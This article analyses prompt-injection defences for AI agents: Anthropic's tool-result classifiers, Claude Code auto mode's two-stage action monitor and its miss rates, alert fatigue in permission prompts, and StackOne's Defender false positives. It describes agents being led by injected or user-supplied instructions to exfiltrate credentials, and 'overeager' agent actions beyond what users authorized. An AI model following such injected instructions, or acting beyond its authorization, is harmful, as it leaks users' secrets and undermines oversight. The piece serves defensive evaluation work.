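| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped few attacks, and the improved ones stopped more than three-quarters. Anthropic changed both the classifiers and what happens after a flag, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from better detection.

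The post does not report the classifiers' false-positive rate or how many harmless tasks the agent completed with them. A classifier could also reduce attacks by flagging far more pages, so the 1.4% cannot be compared with results from detectors tested at a fixed false-positive rate.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

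Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation. Anthropic ran the Claude Code and computer use tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those tests measure the model's own resistance, not the detectors. In a separate area, its safeguards against misuse in hacking, Anthropic is tolerating false alarms by temporarily using a wider safety margin while it works to lower its classifiers' false-positive rate.

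Screening every result before the model processes it adds delay. Anthropic accepts this delay, according to *How we contain Claude across products*, because once an injection has made an agent send out data, the log contains only a successful, authorized request, so a later search may find nothing suspicious.

### A second check before each action

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or edited a file. Auto mode replaces most of these questions with a classifier, a language model that judges each proposed action. Actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, skip this check.

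The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An injection in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives the tool call without the instruction, and the call does not fit the user's request.

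The check has two stages. First, the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block in case of doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized ("overeager" actions), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

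| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850, and the second would clear all but 40 of them. But the second stage also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had caught. With only 52 cases, the overall miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

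These figures are for the classifier that judges actions. The post gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the probe that screens tool results.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a single retry. Ending the session at every false alarm would make the agent unreliable in long sessions. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, a session with 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

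False alarms alone would rarely reach the limit of 20, because 20 would take about 5,000 actions on average. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because a retry may closely resemble the action the classifier just blocked.

Customer reports give little evidence of how often the blocks are wrong. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. However, the figure does not separate correct blocks from false alarms. If sessions averaged 26 checked actions, a 0.4% false-positive rate alone would produce at least one block in about 10% of them. One Gusto engineer did say the blocks he saw made sense.

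A second check also takes time and computing power, but the extra amount is modest here because both stages process nearly the same text, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation. Kale and Vishwanath's probes, by comparison, would send tens of thousands of results per million to a separate model. Even a small detector adds some delay when it flags nothing. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard added 0.7 to 1.1 seconds per AgentDojo task.

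### Attack success with and without the checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times, and included OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, which has a similar automatic review:

| Agent | No checks | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
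| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without help. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, too few to show much about what auto mode adds. Automatic review had a clearer effect on Codex, reducing successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720.

The comparison between the companies calls for caution because the attacks were designed to beat an older Claude model and the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its review before Anthropic published the results.

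The test did not measure false alarms in either product. Anthropic had strengthened auto mode's classifier after attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The change reduced the classifier's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Stricter rules can also block more harmless actions, but the post gives no updated false-positive rate.

Checks on tool results and actions also do little when the malicious instruction comes through the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a seemingly ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a classifier has no anomaly to detect when the user supplies the instruction. Blocking the agent's access to the credentials or to the outside address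 would have stopped the theft.

### Asking the user: alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing many warnings about things that turn out to be harmless. Axelsson had no evidence of it from computer security, but there is now some from users of Claude Code, an AI agent. Anthropic found in an early count that they approved about 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

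If 97% of proposed commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. While the testers worked with Claude Code on a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

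Testers became less attentive as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change.

These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

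Data from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Too many permission requests also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off the requests for shell commands.

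Asking the user can therefore waste most of a detector's correct flags. Suppose a detector catches 80% of injections and users reject 13.6% of the flagged ones, as the testers did with dangerous commands. This would stop only 11% of the attacks, compared with 80% if the flagged results were dropped without asking.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Claude Code's requests covered routine commands as well as suspicious ones. People might pay more attention to a question that appears only after a detector flags something. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. But they may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger.

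Products can also be designed to need the user's permission less often. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, which restricts the files it can change and blocks network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a filter in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These arrangements reserve the user's attention for actions where a mistake would be serious.

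Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One of the Gusto engineers leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on such systems.

### StackOne: false alarms on business records

A company can also reduce the number of false alarms instead of the harm each one does. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, worked on this for its detector, Defender. Dingeto reports in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* that an early version flagged about 7% of harmless records from personnel, recruiting and customer-management systems. The figure is StackOne's own, from a test on 940 records.

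The flagged text included "restrictAbsenceEdit" (the name of a setting in personnel software), "Bulk updated description" (an entry in a customer activity log) and "Delete Test Field" (an administrator's label). All three resemble commands, which Defender had learned to treat as suspicious. Its harmless training examples included nothing like these records.

StackOne made two changes. First, it retrained the detector on harmless text that resembles attacks, taken from business records, emails, several languages and programming tools. Whenever it found a new kind of false alarm in use, it collected more examples of that kind and retrained again. Second, it added a small filter that examines each field in a record and skips those with little room for an injection, such as dates, version numbers and random identifiers. The filter removes about 45% of the fields, which also makes the detector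 faster:

| Version | False-positive rate | Average time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 7% | not given |
| Retrained | about 1.7% | 83 ms |
| Retrained, with the filter | about 0.2% | 45 ms |

On 940 records, 0.2% is only about two false alarms, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. The test records also come from the same kinds of business software as some of the training examples. When Shire and Kim retrained a detector on harmless prompts resembling attacks, its false alarms almost disappeared on similar prompts but barely changed on prompts from other sources.

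Defender did better than that on ToolACE, a public collection of business software responses that StackOne had not used for training. It flagged about 0.9% of the harmless texts. For a company with different tools, 0.9% is probably a better guide than 0.2%.

Dingeto gives no detection rate before or after the changes, so these figures don't show whether Defender now misses more attacks. Training on harmless look-alikes can make a detector miss more attacks, as happened with PIGuard when Li and Liu added more of them.

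The filter could also cause misses, because Defender never scores a field that the filter wrongly skips. The filter cannot prevent false alarms in names, descriptions and message bodies. Defender has to score those fields because people write freely in them, and Dingeto expects attackers to use them too.
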